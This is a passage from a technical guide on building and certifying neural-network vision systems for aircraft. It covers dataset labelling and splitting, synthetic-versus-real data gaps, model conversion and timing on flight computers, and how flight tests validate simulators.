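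Traffic images also have the opposite problem. The team knows where its own target was, but another aircraft may have flown through the background. If nobody labels that aircraft, a network's correct detection of it is counted as a false alarm. As a cross-check, Daedalean recorded ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Programs and trained annotators then examined the video image by image, because a glider that broadcasts nothing can only be found that way.

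Reviewers should check a random sample of the finished labels, drawn from many flights, without seeing the network's answers. If they find no serious error in 300 independent labels, the team can again use the rule n = 3/p to say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent have one. The team should also label unusable images. Yemaya Bordain, who worked on PilotEye at Daedalean, told Zoldi in *AI, Data and Discipline* that engineers should deliberately collect "garbage" inputs and mark them as such, so that the model learns what is out of scope.

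Each image should be stored with its flight, time, camera, calibration, position, weather and label history. Dario and colleagues relied on such records when they checked 12,212 LARD training images against the approach limits they had set. Only 7,868, or 64 percent, were inside the limits. They could remove the rest because LARD stores the position and tilt for every synthetic image, but they could not check the weather in the same way because LARD does not record it.

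The team also needs to freeze and number each release of the data. LARD's first description lists 103 real images, whereas Chigot and colleagues count 1,800 in a later release, so a score on LARD's real images is ambiguous unless it comes with a version number. If someone corrects a label, the team should put the correction in a new release and rerun any result that depended on the old one.

Checking the recordings quickly is just as important. Acubed's crews shipped 4-terabyte drives back to the office, where engineers inspected the image quality. Smith counts two losses in about 120 recordings. An operating mistake at three in the morning caused one. The team also had to go back to Chicago after losing a drive with the data from O'Hare and Midway, which are among the most difficult airports to collect data at.

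### How much variety the money bought

Avionics News reported that by 2023 Daedalean had 1.2 million images from 500 hours of video, including 7,000 encounters. At six images a second, 500 hours would give 10.8 million images, so the company probably kept only the useful parts. Sourcehere's product description of Ailumina Vista gives a later figure of more than 1,200 flight hours, but these are hours of testing the system. No newer count of images or encounters appears to be public.

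Amazon released a comparable collection, the Airborne Object Tracking data set, in 2021 from its work on delivery drones. The images are greyscale and come from sequences of about two minutes, most with one planned encounter. People outside Amazon can use the data set to train and compare detectors, but a network trained on it would face a domain gap when used with Daedalean's colour camera.

The number of images is a poor measure of either dataset's value. Acubed's *Advancing Airfield Safety* reports 1.3 million images from three days of taxiing at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, slightly more than Daedalean had gathered in 500 hours.

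| Collection | Images | Separate situations |
|---|---|---|
| Daedalean, 2023 | 1.2 million | 7,000 encounters |
| Amazon, 2021 | 5.9 million | 4,943 sequences in 164 hours |
| Acubed at Dallas-Fort Worth | 1.3 million | 5 taxi sessions at one airport |

The Dallas images may be suitable for finding debris and obstacles on the ground, but they cover only one airport in one short spell of weather. Daedalean's 7,000 encounters would provide more evidence, though less than the number suggests. If the company kept a fifth of them for the final test, it would have 1,400. If each is treated as an independent trial, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Detecting all 1,400 would support a claim that the system misses no more than about one encounter in 470.

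### Splitting the data without leaks

Splitting video frames at random between training and test sets invalidates the test, because most test frames have a near copy in the training data. Suppose each encounter has 90 frames, and 80 percent of all frames go into training and 20 percent into the test set. A test frame has no immediate neighbour in training only if the frames before and after it are both in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent of test frames have a neighbour in the training data that was taken a sixth of a second earlier or later.

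If the network misses 1 percent of aircraft in encounters from its training data and 8 percent in new ones, a test that uses other frames from the training encounters will show a miss rate of about 1 percent. Recording more frames per second makes this leak between training and test data worse. A leak into the validation data is also harmful, because the team will choose whichever version best memorises the training encounters.

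The remedy is to split the data by groups of related images instead of by single frames. Xwing grouped its images by landing, and Dario and colleagues grouped theirs by runway. The table gives a suitable grouping for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Images that must stay in the same set |
|---|---|
| It works on new approaches to known runways | All from one approach, or preferably one flight |
| It works at new airports | All from one airport |
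| It detects aircraft it has never seen | All of one target aircraft |
| It works on another installation | All from one camera and aircraft |

To test whether a model works at new airports, it is safer to split the data by airport than by runway. Each landing direction on a strip counts as a separate runway, and parallel runways share the same buildings and hills, so a split by runway can put the same surroundings in both the training and test sets. Bougacha and colleagues used half of their airports for training and the other half for testing.

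Synthetic images can also leak between training and test sets. *LARD 2.0* renders the same camera positions in several programs, so splitting the data by image could put one version of a scene in the training set and another in the test set. A team that wants to test on real images of an unfamiliar airport must also keep simulated images of that airport out of training.

Grouping shows how little independent data a project has. Dario and colleagues' validation set has 1,458 images but only 5 runways. A company that hires the same two aircraft for all its encounters has only two targets, however many images it takes. Assigning groups purely at random may leave a small test set with no snow or no coast, so the team should check the coverage of each set and fix the split before training starts.

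### What simulators supply and what they get wrong

The traffic detector must detect aircraft as close as 10 metres, and nobody will fly that close to collect images. A simulator can produce the encounter thousands of times, over any terrain, with exact labels. It can also produce routine images quickly. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours of computing for each program's set of images, and labelling took minutes. Their full set has about 110,000 images of 260 airports, whereas Acubed needed 81 days of flying to cover 100 airports.

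Synthetic data still needs checking. The team planned roughly 150,000 images but discarded many because the camera was below ground or inside a hill, or because the runway had missing markings or an implausibly uneven surface. Runway positions also differ by a few metres between programs, enough to spoil the labels, so the team measured the runway corners separately in each one.

Other errors are harder to see:

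- **Haze** reduces contrast with distance. If visibility means the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, an object at distance d keeps a share of e^(−3d/V) in visibility V. With 10 kilometres of visibility, an aircraft keeps 74 percent of its contrast at 1 kilometre and 41 percent at 3. An image filter that whitens everything equally leaves distant aircraft too easy to see.
- **Texture** can be wrong or out of date. Three of the programs in *LARD 2.0* drape satellite photographs over the ground, and these virtual globes cannot simulate cloud or changing weather.
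- **Sensor noise** and blur depend on the particular camera, its exposure and the vibration of its mounting. Acubed matched its simulator's resolution, lens and exposure to the real camera, which removes only the differences that engineers know how to set.
- **Airflow** shakes the aircraft and changes how it responds, so a smooth simulated approach can leave out the movements that make real images difficult.

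*LAA3D* (2025), a dataset of real and simulated images of low-flying aircraft, compares the two kinds by brightness, noise and fine detail. Such checks can reveal that simulated images are too clean, but passing them does not make the scenes relevant to another task. The 600,000 simulated images come from 267 sequences, and most of the aircraft are within 100 metres of the camera, whereas a traffic detector needs to find aircraft much farther away.

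### The gap in runway detection

Researchers can use LARD to train a model on synthetic images and test it on real ones. Researchers did this with YOLOv8n, a small, fast object detector, and with a version they had modified for runways. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the runways, places the boxes more accurately and produces fewer false boxes.

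| Test images | YOLOv8n | Modified version | Modified version, test images twice as wide and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| Real, ordinary | 0.586 | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| Real, difficult | 0.348 | 0.413 | 0.517 |

The apparent domain gap in the first column is large, 0.168 on ordinary images and 0.406 on difficult ones. Giving the modified network larger images, without retraining, cut the gap on ordinary images from 0.149 to 0.041 (last column), so artificial-looking training images are not the main cause there. Many of the real frames are wider than the synthetic ones, so a distant runway probably lost more detail when the program shrank them. Comparing two unrelated test sets mixes differences in realism with differences in runway size, camera and weather.

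Validating only on synthetic images can lead a team to choose a worse model. In the same experiments, one change to the network's design gave the biggest improvement of its kind on synthetic images but lowered the score on every set of real images.

Bougacha and colleagues found that a network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from four other programs. Training on all five gave the best average result, so mixing simulators probably stops a network from relying on the quirks of one. However, they published no scores on real images, and all five programs could share the same fault.

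Chigot and colleagues tested on real images of 8 airports that appeared in no training set, 200 taken by day and 200 by night. Their real training data had 1,000 daytime images from 19 airports. The synthetic data had 10,000 images, half of them at night, from 199 airports. Scores are average precision out of 100.

| Training data | Real, day | Real, night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
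| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Domain adaptation here adds a term to the loss function that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways in the same way. It improves results by less than one point, which is too small a gain to trust with only 8 airports. Synthetic images improve results at night by far more, and that improvement is very likely genuine.

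On daytime images, training on synthetic images alone worked nearly as well as training on real ones, but the synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports, so the result does not show that a synthetic image is as useful as a real one. The drop from 57.6 to 43.2 does not measure the domain gap at night, because night images may simply be harder. Separating the two causes would have required a network trained on real night images, which the researchers did not have.

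### Correcting a simulator with flight data

A simulator that trains a model to fly must reproduce forces as well as images, and developers can use flight data to correct the simulator directly. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic example, a racing drone from the University of Zurich called Swift. Swift learned to race mainly by trial and error in a simulator, and it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

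The engineers first flew the real drone around the track while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They compared its movement with the simulator's prediction for the same commands, and its own position estimates with the recorded truth. They then fitted statistical models to the differences, added them to the simulator and continued training. In simple form:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + learned correction

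The correction is reliable only near the speeds and manoeuvres in the recordings. Swift flew one small drone on one known track, whereas an airliner's simulator would need flight data across its range of weights, speeds and weather.

*Learning on the Fly* (2025), from the same laboratory, describes a faster method. A drone keeps refining its simulator with new flight data and adapts its controller to wind or an added load within five seconds of training. An aircraft maker that must freeze its model could still use the method on the ground between releases.

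For a runway camera, the corresponding measurement is the distance between where the network places a runway corner and where the corner really is. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator built to produce such errors for landings in very low visibility, along with labels for the conditions. Acubed also uses its real recordings to generate synthetic ones, for example of a wet runway or cloud shadows. In both cases, errors measured in real flights have to confirm the simulated ones before anyone relies on them.

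### A rule for judging synthetic evidence

Simulated images can look convincing and still give a misleading estimate of a system's error rate. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a measure of realism. They use an image-recognition network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then check whether simulated coastal airports, for instance, are closer to real coastal airports than to real desert ones. They state that the measure is not a safety threshold and that directly comparing a system's performance on real and simulated data gives stronger evidence of usefulness.

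Before using synthetic results, a team should measure how much the network's performance differs between real and simulated data on matched cases, and it should keep real data in the final test set. To make a matched case, the team flies a real approach, records the aircraft's position, the time and the weather, recreates the approach in the simulator, and runs the same frozen network on both. The matched cases must not use flights that the engineers used to tune the simulator.

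Suppose the team does this for 500 independent approaches:

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in reality** | 455 | 5 |
| **Missed in reality** | 30 | 10 |

The real miss rate is 40 out of 500, or 8 percent, and the simulated rate is 15 out of 500, or 3 percent. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2.7 to 7.3. If the simulator gives a 4 percent miss rate for similar approaches that nobody has flown, the team should plan for about 11 percent.

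Individual disagreements between simulation and reality matter as much as the gap between their overall failure rates. If 25 approaches had failed only in simulation and 25 only in reality, the two rates would be equal, but the simulator would have been wrong about 50 approaches. Inspecting those approaches may reveal a cause, such as glare that the simulator renders too weakly.

The gap between real and synthetic results in clear daylight is a poor guide to the gap in fog or at night, so the team needs matched real and synthetic cases in each important condition. The final test set should contain real images of every condition that an aircraft can safely record. The team should report results on those images separately from the synthetic results, because a large simulated set could outweigh a small real one in a combined score.

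The team will have no real encounter to compare with a simulated one in which the other aircraft is 10 metres away. It can compare real and simulated encounters at 500, 300 and 150 metres and check whether the difference between them grows as the aircraft gets closer. If the difference stays small, that gives some support to the simulated results at 10 metres, but they are still an extrapolation, and the team has to treat them as one in the safety case.

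## Moving the model to the flight computer and testing it there

Test results from a training server apply only to that version of the model on that server. The inference model, the version converted for the aircraft's smaller computer, may give slightly different answers. It also has to give them on time, which tests on the server don't check. The training software is too large to inspect. In 2021, Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ source files in TensorFlow, a widely used training framework. They suggest measuring the important properties again on the flight computer wherever the team cannot prove that conversion preserved them.

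### How conversion can change the answers

Conversion usually starts with exporting the network to a neutral file format such as ONNX, which stores its operations and weights. Other tools then rebuild the network from that file. The rebuilt network may treat the pixels at the edge of an image differently from the original, or expect the colours in a different order. Some operations have to change deliberately. For example, dropout switches off random neurons during training to discourage overfitting and must be inactive in flight.

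Even a correct conversion can change the last digits of the model's output, because computers round after each operation and the flight computer may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. To find conversion errors, the team runs the same images through both versions of the model and compares the results layer by layer. Rounding causes tiny differences throughout, while a misread operation usually causes a large difference that starts at a particular layer.

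**Quantization** stores numbers with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. To convert a value x:

q = round(x/s) − z,  s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

α and β are the ends of the range to represent, n is the number of bits, and z shifts the result to fit the available integers. For a range of 0 to 6 and 8 bits, the step s is 0.024, so rounding changes a value by at most 0.012, but every value above 6 becomes 6. A range of 0 to 60 would avoid most of this clipping but make each step ten times larger.

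The team often fixes the range in advance by running sample images through the network. If none of the images has a low sun, glare may produce values beyond the range, and the network will then perform worse in glare. The samples should cover the ODD and come from the training or validation data, so that the test data stay independent. Cima and colleagues recommend simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights can adapt to it and the team tests a model that already includes its effects.

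**Pruning** removes weights that contribute little to the result, and engineers usually then train the remaining weights further. In one experiment that Cima and colleagues cite, researchers removed about 30 percent of the operations from an image classifier, and its error rate fell from 6.75 to 6.60 percent. An average error rate can stay low even if pruning makes the model worse in rare conditions. If pruning raised the detector's miss rate in low sun and haze from 20 to 30 percent, the overall rate in the earlier example would rise only from 1.19 to 1.29 percent. A pruned and retrained network is a new model, so the team needs to repeat the labelled tests for each condition.

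**Compilation** turns the network into instructions for a particular processor or accelerator (a chip designed to do many multiplications at once). The compiler may merge operations, and some frameworks time many versions of an operation and keep the fastest. If that search runs again when the computer starts, the aircraft may use code that nobody tested. The team should make the choice once, compare the compiled model's outputs with the trained model's, and check that every aircraft carries an identical file. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the development environment, which would include a new compiler version.

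### How close the two versions must be

The inference model only has to match the trained one closely enough to still meet its requirements. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate the permitted difference. Suppose the average error must stay below 0.07 and the trained model achieves 0.053. If no output of the inference model differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the inference model's average error cannot exceed 0.07. The team repeats the calculation for each performance measure and uses the smallest result as its limit.

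For a network that estimates an aircraft's weight, the strictest measure gave a limit of 0.008. Valot and colleagues compared several versions on 4,288 samples:

| Number format | Largest difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Pass |
| BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits | 0.02 | Fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Pass |
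| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Pass |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | Fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | Fail |

Only the version in the first row ran on the embedded processor. The others ran on an Intel server, so they show the effect of the number format but not of the flight hardware. For a second network, the paper rates 14-bit integers as a failure, although the printed difference of 0.01 is below the printed limit of 0.015. Rounding in the printed figures may explain the discrepancy. Daedalean states its computing needs in 8-bit operations, a coarser format than any in the table. The results don't rule out 8-bit operations for a detector trained to tolerate the rounding they introduce, but they show that a team cannot assume the format will work.

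A detector needs an extra check because small numerical differences can change its decisions. If it reports boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, a drop of 0.008 removes a box that had 0.504. The team can count the aircraft in its test data whose confidence is this close to the threshold and treat them all as missed. Changes in box position also need a strict limit, because a sideways shift of one pixel cuts the overlap score of a 7-pixel-wide box to 0.75.

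Comparing the two versions needs no labels, so the team can use large amounts of raw video. Valot and colleagues warn that the test set alone may not be enough for this check. If 300,000 independent images show no difference above the limit, the rule n = 3/p supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 images will exceed the limit. An average is weaker evidence, because an average difference in confidence of 0.001 could mean perfect agreement on 999 images and a missed aircraft on the thousandth.

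### Fitting 54 tiles into one second

The traffic detector's images are 4,290 by 2,800 pixels, so each needs 9 columns and 6 rows of 512-pixel tiles, or 54 tiles in all. If the system must process one image each second and processes the tiles one at a time, each tile can take at most 1,000/54 = 18.5 milliseconds.

That figure leaves no time for anything else, and an aircraft on the border between two tiles would be split. The table shows the effect of reserving 200 milliseconds for the camera, pre-processing and tracker, and then also overlapping neighbouring tiles by 64 pixels.

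| Arrangement | Tiles each second | Time per tile |
|---|---|---|
| One image a second | 54 | 18.5 ms |
| With 200 ms reserved for other work | 54 | 14.8 ms |
| With the reserve and overlapping tiles | 70 | 11.4 ms |
| Six images a second, no reserve or overlap | 324 | 3.1 ms |

Processing delays also reduce warning time. An aircraft at 140 knots moves about 72 metres in a second, so two such aircraft flying head-on from 3 kilometres apart meet in about 21 seconds. If the tracker needs detections in three images, taken a second apart, and the last one takes a second to process, the pilot gets the first report after 3 seconds, when the aircraft are about 430 metres closer.

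The requirements should limit both the interval between results and their age, counted from the moment the camera took the image, because a system can produce results frequently and still deliver each one late. For example, if the camera, network and tracker each take a second and work on successive images at the same time, a result comes out every second but describes the scene as it was 3 seconds earlier.

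### Why the worst case is hard to bound

The worst-case execution time is an upper limit on how long a program can take on given hardware. The average time cannot replace this limit. For example, processing 54 tiles at an average of 15 milliseconds each takes 810 milliseconds, but if each tile could take 25 milliseconds, the total could reach 1,350 and miss the deadline. The longest measured time is not a safe limit either, because a rarer sequence of events may take longer.

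The running time of a neural network's own code is unusually easy to analyse because the code performs nearly the same multiplications for every image. One exception is the step that merges overlapping boxes, which takes longer when the network outputs many boxes, so the team should cap their number.

Most of the difficulty in predicting how long the model will take to run comes from the processor. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* explains that the time an instruction takes depends on what the processor did before and, on a chip with several cores, on what the other cores are doing. For example, the time to read a number depends on whether it is still in the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data.

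Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector for 12-megapixel images can have around 100 million weights. At one byte each, reading them for each of 54 tiles would move 5.4 gigabytes through memory every second. The weights are far too large for an ordinary cache, so the network competes with other programs for main memory. If that competition raises the time per tile from 15 to 20 milliseconds, the total rises from 810 to 1,080 milliseconds, and the detector misses its deadline even though its code hasn't changed.

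EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) describes an acceptable way to deal with this problem at levels A, B and C. The company identifies the interference channels, the shared parts of the chip through which one program can delay another, and verifies its protection against each. If it has shown that the protection works, it can time a program running alone. Otherwise it must calculate the worst-case time and confirm it on the real processor with all the software running. EASA warns that a simulation is less likely than a test on the chip itself to reproduce the chip's internal behaviour.

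At level C, the company can skip the interference analysis if its safety assessment doesn't require strict separation between programs, but it must then test all the software together. The guidance does not apply if everything on the chip is level D or E. The American counterpart, the FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024), does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several sequences of instructions at once, because industry and the authorities have too little experience with it. The simplest option is to switch that feature off.

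### Graphics processors, custom chips and generated code

Engineers usually train networks on graphics processors, which are fast enough for the detector but difficult to certify. EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) classes them as complex off-the-shelf devices. To follow it, a company must obtain the manufacturer's list of known faults, deal with those that affect its product, and justify any use outside the specified temperatures or voltages. The company must also account for microcode, the built-in low-level program that controls the chip, if the manufacturer has not qualified it. Only some of these objectives apply at level C. The FAA's counterpart is *AC 20-152A* (2022).

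Daedalean describes its attempts to meet these expectations in Appendix B of the study by Cima and colleagues, which it kept confidential until January 2024. Manufacturers rarely published known faults, and Daedalean could not get enough information even after signing confidentiality agreements. One AMD chip came with about 650 kilobytes of secret microcode. Some processors also change speed with temperature. Manufacturers may disable faulty areas of a large chip and sell it under the same name, so two apparently identical chips can take different times to do the same work, and a timing test on one would be a poor guide to the other.

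Daedalean therefore prefers field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. Its products needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera. An FPGA gives the team control over memory and scheduling, but the team also has to verify its own circuits, instruction set and compiler. EASA expects the team to check the timing across the possible temperatures, supply voltages and manufacturing variations.

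The appendix is one company's account, written around 2021, and defends that company's choice of hardware. It also notes that the timing of graphics processors is easier to analyse because their cores run the same short program on different data almost in step. Daedalean calls compliance with the multi-core guidance hard but not infeasible. That guidance exempts interactions with a graphics processor that works under another core's control and is linked to that core only by conventional avionics data buses. The exemption does not cover a graphics processor that shares memory with the main processor, as on many compact chips.

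Smaller networks can run on an ordinary processor. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code, one layer at a time, so that engineers can calculate an upper limit on each layer's running time. The researchers, from Airbus and two French research institutions, consider aviation "not yet ready to embed dedicated accelerators".

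An extension of the tool divides a network among four cores. For a network based on the image classifier GoogLeNet, the calculated worst-case time fell by only 8 percent, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles, because two layers that the tool could not divide took 83 percent of the time. In the part with parallel branches, the calculated time fell by 46 percent and the measured time by 31 percent. That part alone still took 186 million cycles on the test board, or 0.19 seconds at a billion cycles a second, which is ten times the limit for one of the detector's tiles.

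The worst-case figures do not apply to the test board, because the analysis tool did not support the board's processor. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated them for a different processor and added a margin for interference between cores instead of analysing it. They measured heavy interference while the cores were loading the input. The method makes the code predictable, but a team still needs a processor that its timing tools can model.

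### The test sequence and its pass criteria

Once the inference model is on its flight computer, the team can run the tests below. The temperatures are the detector's published limits, which refer to DO-160G, the standard for environmental tests of airborne equipment. The "specified" times and gaps have to come from the safety assessment.

| Test | What the team does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
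| Replay | Feeds labelled test recordings to the flight computer at their original speed | Miss and false alarm rates meet their limits overall and in each difficult condition |
| Output comparison | Runs the same images through the trained model on the server | No difference exceeds the calculated limit, and engineers can explain every aircraft that only one version finds |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Connects the computer to simulated camera and aircraft signals, with all other software running | Every result is on time, and no measured time exceeds the calculated worst case |
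| Heat and cold | Repeats one recording from −15 to +55 °C, and briefly at −20 and +70 °C | Outputs match those at room temperature, with no late results |
| Vibration | Shakes the camera and computer while the camera films a test scene | Blur stays within the ODD, with no restarts or lost images |
| Power | Lowers and interrupts the supply voltage | The system keeps working, or reports a fault and restarts within the specified time |
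| Sensor faults | Sends frozen, black, overexposed or wrongly timed images | The system reports the fault within the specified time and gives no misleading tracks |
| Dropped frames | Removes single images, random images and long runs | The system marks estimated positions as such, and reports itself unavailable after the specified gap |

Cima and colleagues worry that a flight computer may be too slow to process a large data set. For the traffic detector, the delay is manageable. At one image a second, a test set of 1,400 encounters with 90 images each (126,000 images) would take 35 hours, and the 1.2 million images that Daedalean had in 2023 would take about two weeks. The team should also replay some encounters with their original timing, because the tracker depends on the intervals between images.

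A recording stays the same whatever the system does, so if the autonomous version commands a turn, the recorded view continues as if the aircraft had flown straight. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator can turn the simulated aircraft and generate the new view. The team can also create the heaviest load it expects, with many aircraft in view and every other program busy. The team should include a descent below 300 feet to check that the detector stops reporting traffic and signals that it has stopped.

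Long runs without a late result are reassuring but cannot prove that the model always meets its deadline. After 100 hours without one, the rule n = 3/p supports only an upper bound of 0.03 late results per hour, which is 3,000 times the usual limit for level C. The claim that the model always meets its deadline therefore depends on the worst-case calculation. The test is a check on that calculation, because a single measured time above the calculated maximum proves it wrong.

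The fault tests matter because the detector's hazard assessment rates silent failures as more severe than reported ones. A frozen image of empty sky can cause a silent failure, because the network will correctly find no aircraft in it. Software can catch this by checking the image's time stamp or by comparing images pixel by pixel, because sensor noise makes it almost impossible for a working camera to produce two identical images.

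The team should also flip bits in the stored weights, since cosmic radiation can do this in flight. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by half its range. AMC 20-152A does not cover these radiation effects, and EASA usually handles them through a separate Certification Review Item. A suitable pass criterion is that the computer either corrects the error or reports a fault before it uses the damaged weight.

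### When hardware limits change the data requirements

If the network is too slow, the team may shrink the images. At half the width and height, an image needs only 15 tiles, and each can take 67 milliseconds instead of 18.5. But an aircraft that appeared 7 pixels wide at 3 kilometres must now be within 1.5 kilometres to appear that wide. Two aircraft closing at 140 knots each would then have about 10 seconds before they meet, instead of 21.

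The overall miss rate may hardly show this loss if most of the test images contain nearby aircraft, so the team has to run the test data again and report the results by distance. It also has to recalculate the coverage of the ODD, because apparent size in pixels is one of the ODD's parameters and every aircraft now covers fewer pixels. The new results may show that the team needs more recordings of aircraft between 1.5 and 3 kilometres away. A smaller network needs similar checks, as well as a new learning curve, because the old one describes a different model. If the team tries several compressed versions, it should use the validation data to choose between them, as with any other models.

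A team can find many of these problems before it collects most of its data. An untrained network takes almost the same time to run as a trained one of the same design, because it does the same arithmetic with different weights. The team can therefore time an untrained network on the intended processor, with the other programs running, to learn which image sizes and networks will run fast enough.

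## Planning and judging flight tests

Flights can reveal faults that recordings and simulators miss, but a campaign may produce only a few dozen useful runs. So before each flight, the team has to decide what it wants to learn and which results would make it stop.

### What only a flight can show

On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board, Daedalean flew a prototype system in Florida. The system uses a camera to guide small aeroplanes to a runway. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the trial in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. Two flights were enough to reveal several problems that tests on runway images could easily have missed.

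While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges because it looked like a runway with two ends. Few teams would think to include such a scene in a simulator.

On one runway, the system underestimated both its distance and its height. It calculates distance by comparing the runway's apparent width with the true width listed in an onboard database, and that entry was slightly wrong. If an entry is 5 percent too small, the calculated distance and height are too small by the same percentage. At 1,850 metres from the runway, the distance error would be 93 metres. The approach angle stays correct because distance and height shrink in the same proportion. Testing the network alone would not reveal this fault, nor would testing in a simulator that uses the same database.

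A third problem was that the prototype's computer could search the full image for runways only once every 1.4 seconds. Between searches, the software estimated where the runway had moved. An aircraft turning at 10 degrees a second swings its camera through 14 degrees in that time. In hard turns, the system lost the runway and took a few seconds to find it again.

Flights also show how pilots react to the system. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests of a two-seat aeroplane that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Just after take-off, any sudden nose-down movement, even a safe one, made the pilot trust the system less. On the ground, the test pilot sometimes took over only because the system taxied too gently. The evidence is thin, since three engineers and two pilots estimated their own trust afterwards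 from recordings. Still, it shows that not every takeover means the system failed, so the team should record the reason for each one, then use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it.

The choice of pilots matters for the same reason. A test pilot who knows that a traffic detector tends to miss gliders will look out for gliders. For landing systems in which a pilot follows displayed guidance, the FAA asks for pilots with varied experience and no special recent practice with the failures under test, and for those failures to occur without warning. The same rules would suit tests of a traffic display.

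### From passive recording to control

A campaign usually increases the component's influence over the flight in stages. The conditions in the last column are suggestions that a team would need to make specific.

| Stage | What happens in the aircraft | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Passive recording | The component runs, but nobody on board sees its output | Every result is on time, and replaying the images on the ground gives the same output |
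| Output shown but unused | An observer watches the output while the pilot flies by normal means | Engineers can explain every wrong or missing output |
| Use with a safety pilot | The component steers, or the pilot follows its advice, while a second person is ready to step in | Errors stay within limits set in advance, and takeovers leave enough height and time |
| Wider conditions | The team adds stronger wind, lower sun, new airports and steeper approaches | Results in each new condition agree with the simulator's predictions |

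The Florida flights belonged mainly to the second stage. A pilot flew the aircraft while FAA observers watched the system's output on a tablet.

Before the third stage, the team has to calculate how much height the pilot needs to take over. If a wrong command can make the aircraft sink at 10 metres a second and the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, the aircraft loses 30 metres before it begins to recover. Daedalean's system was designed to give guidance down to 100 feet (about 30 metres), so the first approaches under its control would have to end much higher.

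In the last stage, it helps to change one condition at a time. If the team tries a new airport, a low sun and a strong crosswind at once and the system fails, the team will not know which one to investigate. Testing conditions separately makes the early part of a campaign slow. Smith recalls that Acubed's cautious start made its managers nervous, because the team was completing airports at well below the rate they needed. The pace rose later, as he had expected.

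A retrained component goes back to the first stage, but the team can do some of that stage's testing without flying by replaying old recordings through the new version.

### What forty landings can prove

Suppose a landing system completes 40 independent approaches without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%, and no authority would approve a landing system based on that result.

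The same 40 landings are much more useful for checking a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that 1 percent of these approaches will fail, and 3 of the 40 do. If the prediction is right, the chance of at least three failures is:

1 − 0.99^40 − 40 × 0.01 × 0.99^39 − 780 × 0.01² × 0.99^38 = 0.75%

Three failures would therefore be strong evidence that the simulator is wrong, at least for the conditions of those flights. The team would have to find the cause, correct the simulator, and test it again on new flights.

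If the flight results match the simulator's predictions, the team can use the simulator to run far more landings than anyone could fly. But a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a small campaign can easily miss a large error. The table shows how often a campaign would reveal that a simulator's predicted failure rate of 1 percent is wrong. The team rejects the simulator after three failures in 40 landings or five in 100.

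| True failure rate | Rejected after 40 landings | Rejected after 100 landings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the simulator is right) | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 56% |
| 10% | 78% | 98% |

If the true failure rate is five times the prediction, 40 landings will usually not reveal the difference. The team can learn more from each landing by recording measurements as well as successes and failures. For example, it can compare the predicted and actual distance from the centre line throughout the approach. If the simulator underestimates errors, the team may then notice this from the size of ordinary errors, long before one is large enough to count as a failure.

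### How authorities approve automatic landing

Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following radio beams from the ground, and the authorities approve the landing systems with the same combination of flights and simulation. In Europe, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) limits how often an automatic landing may go wrong in each of several ways. The middle column gives the limits when wind, weight and all other conditions vary as they do in service, and the right column gives the limits when one condition stays at its worst value and the others vary.

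| Event at touchdown | Usual limit per landing | Limit with one condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Too far along the runway | 10^-6 (beyond 823 metres) | 10^-5 (beyond 914 metres) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line of a 45-metre-wide runway | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| Load above the structural limit | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
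| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |

Showing a failure rate of 10^-6 per landing through flight tests alone would take 3 million landings without a failure. EASA notes that test programmes of about 100 landings have been typical. A company uses these landings to check its simulator, and runs the millions of landings in simulation.

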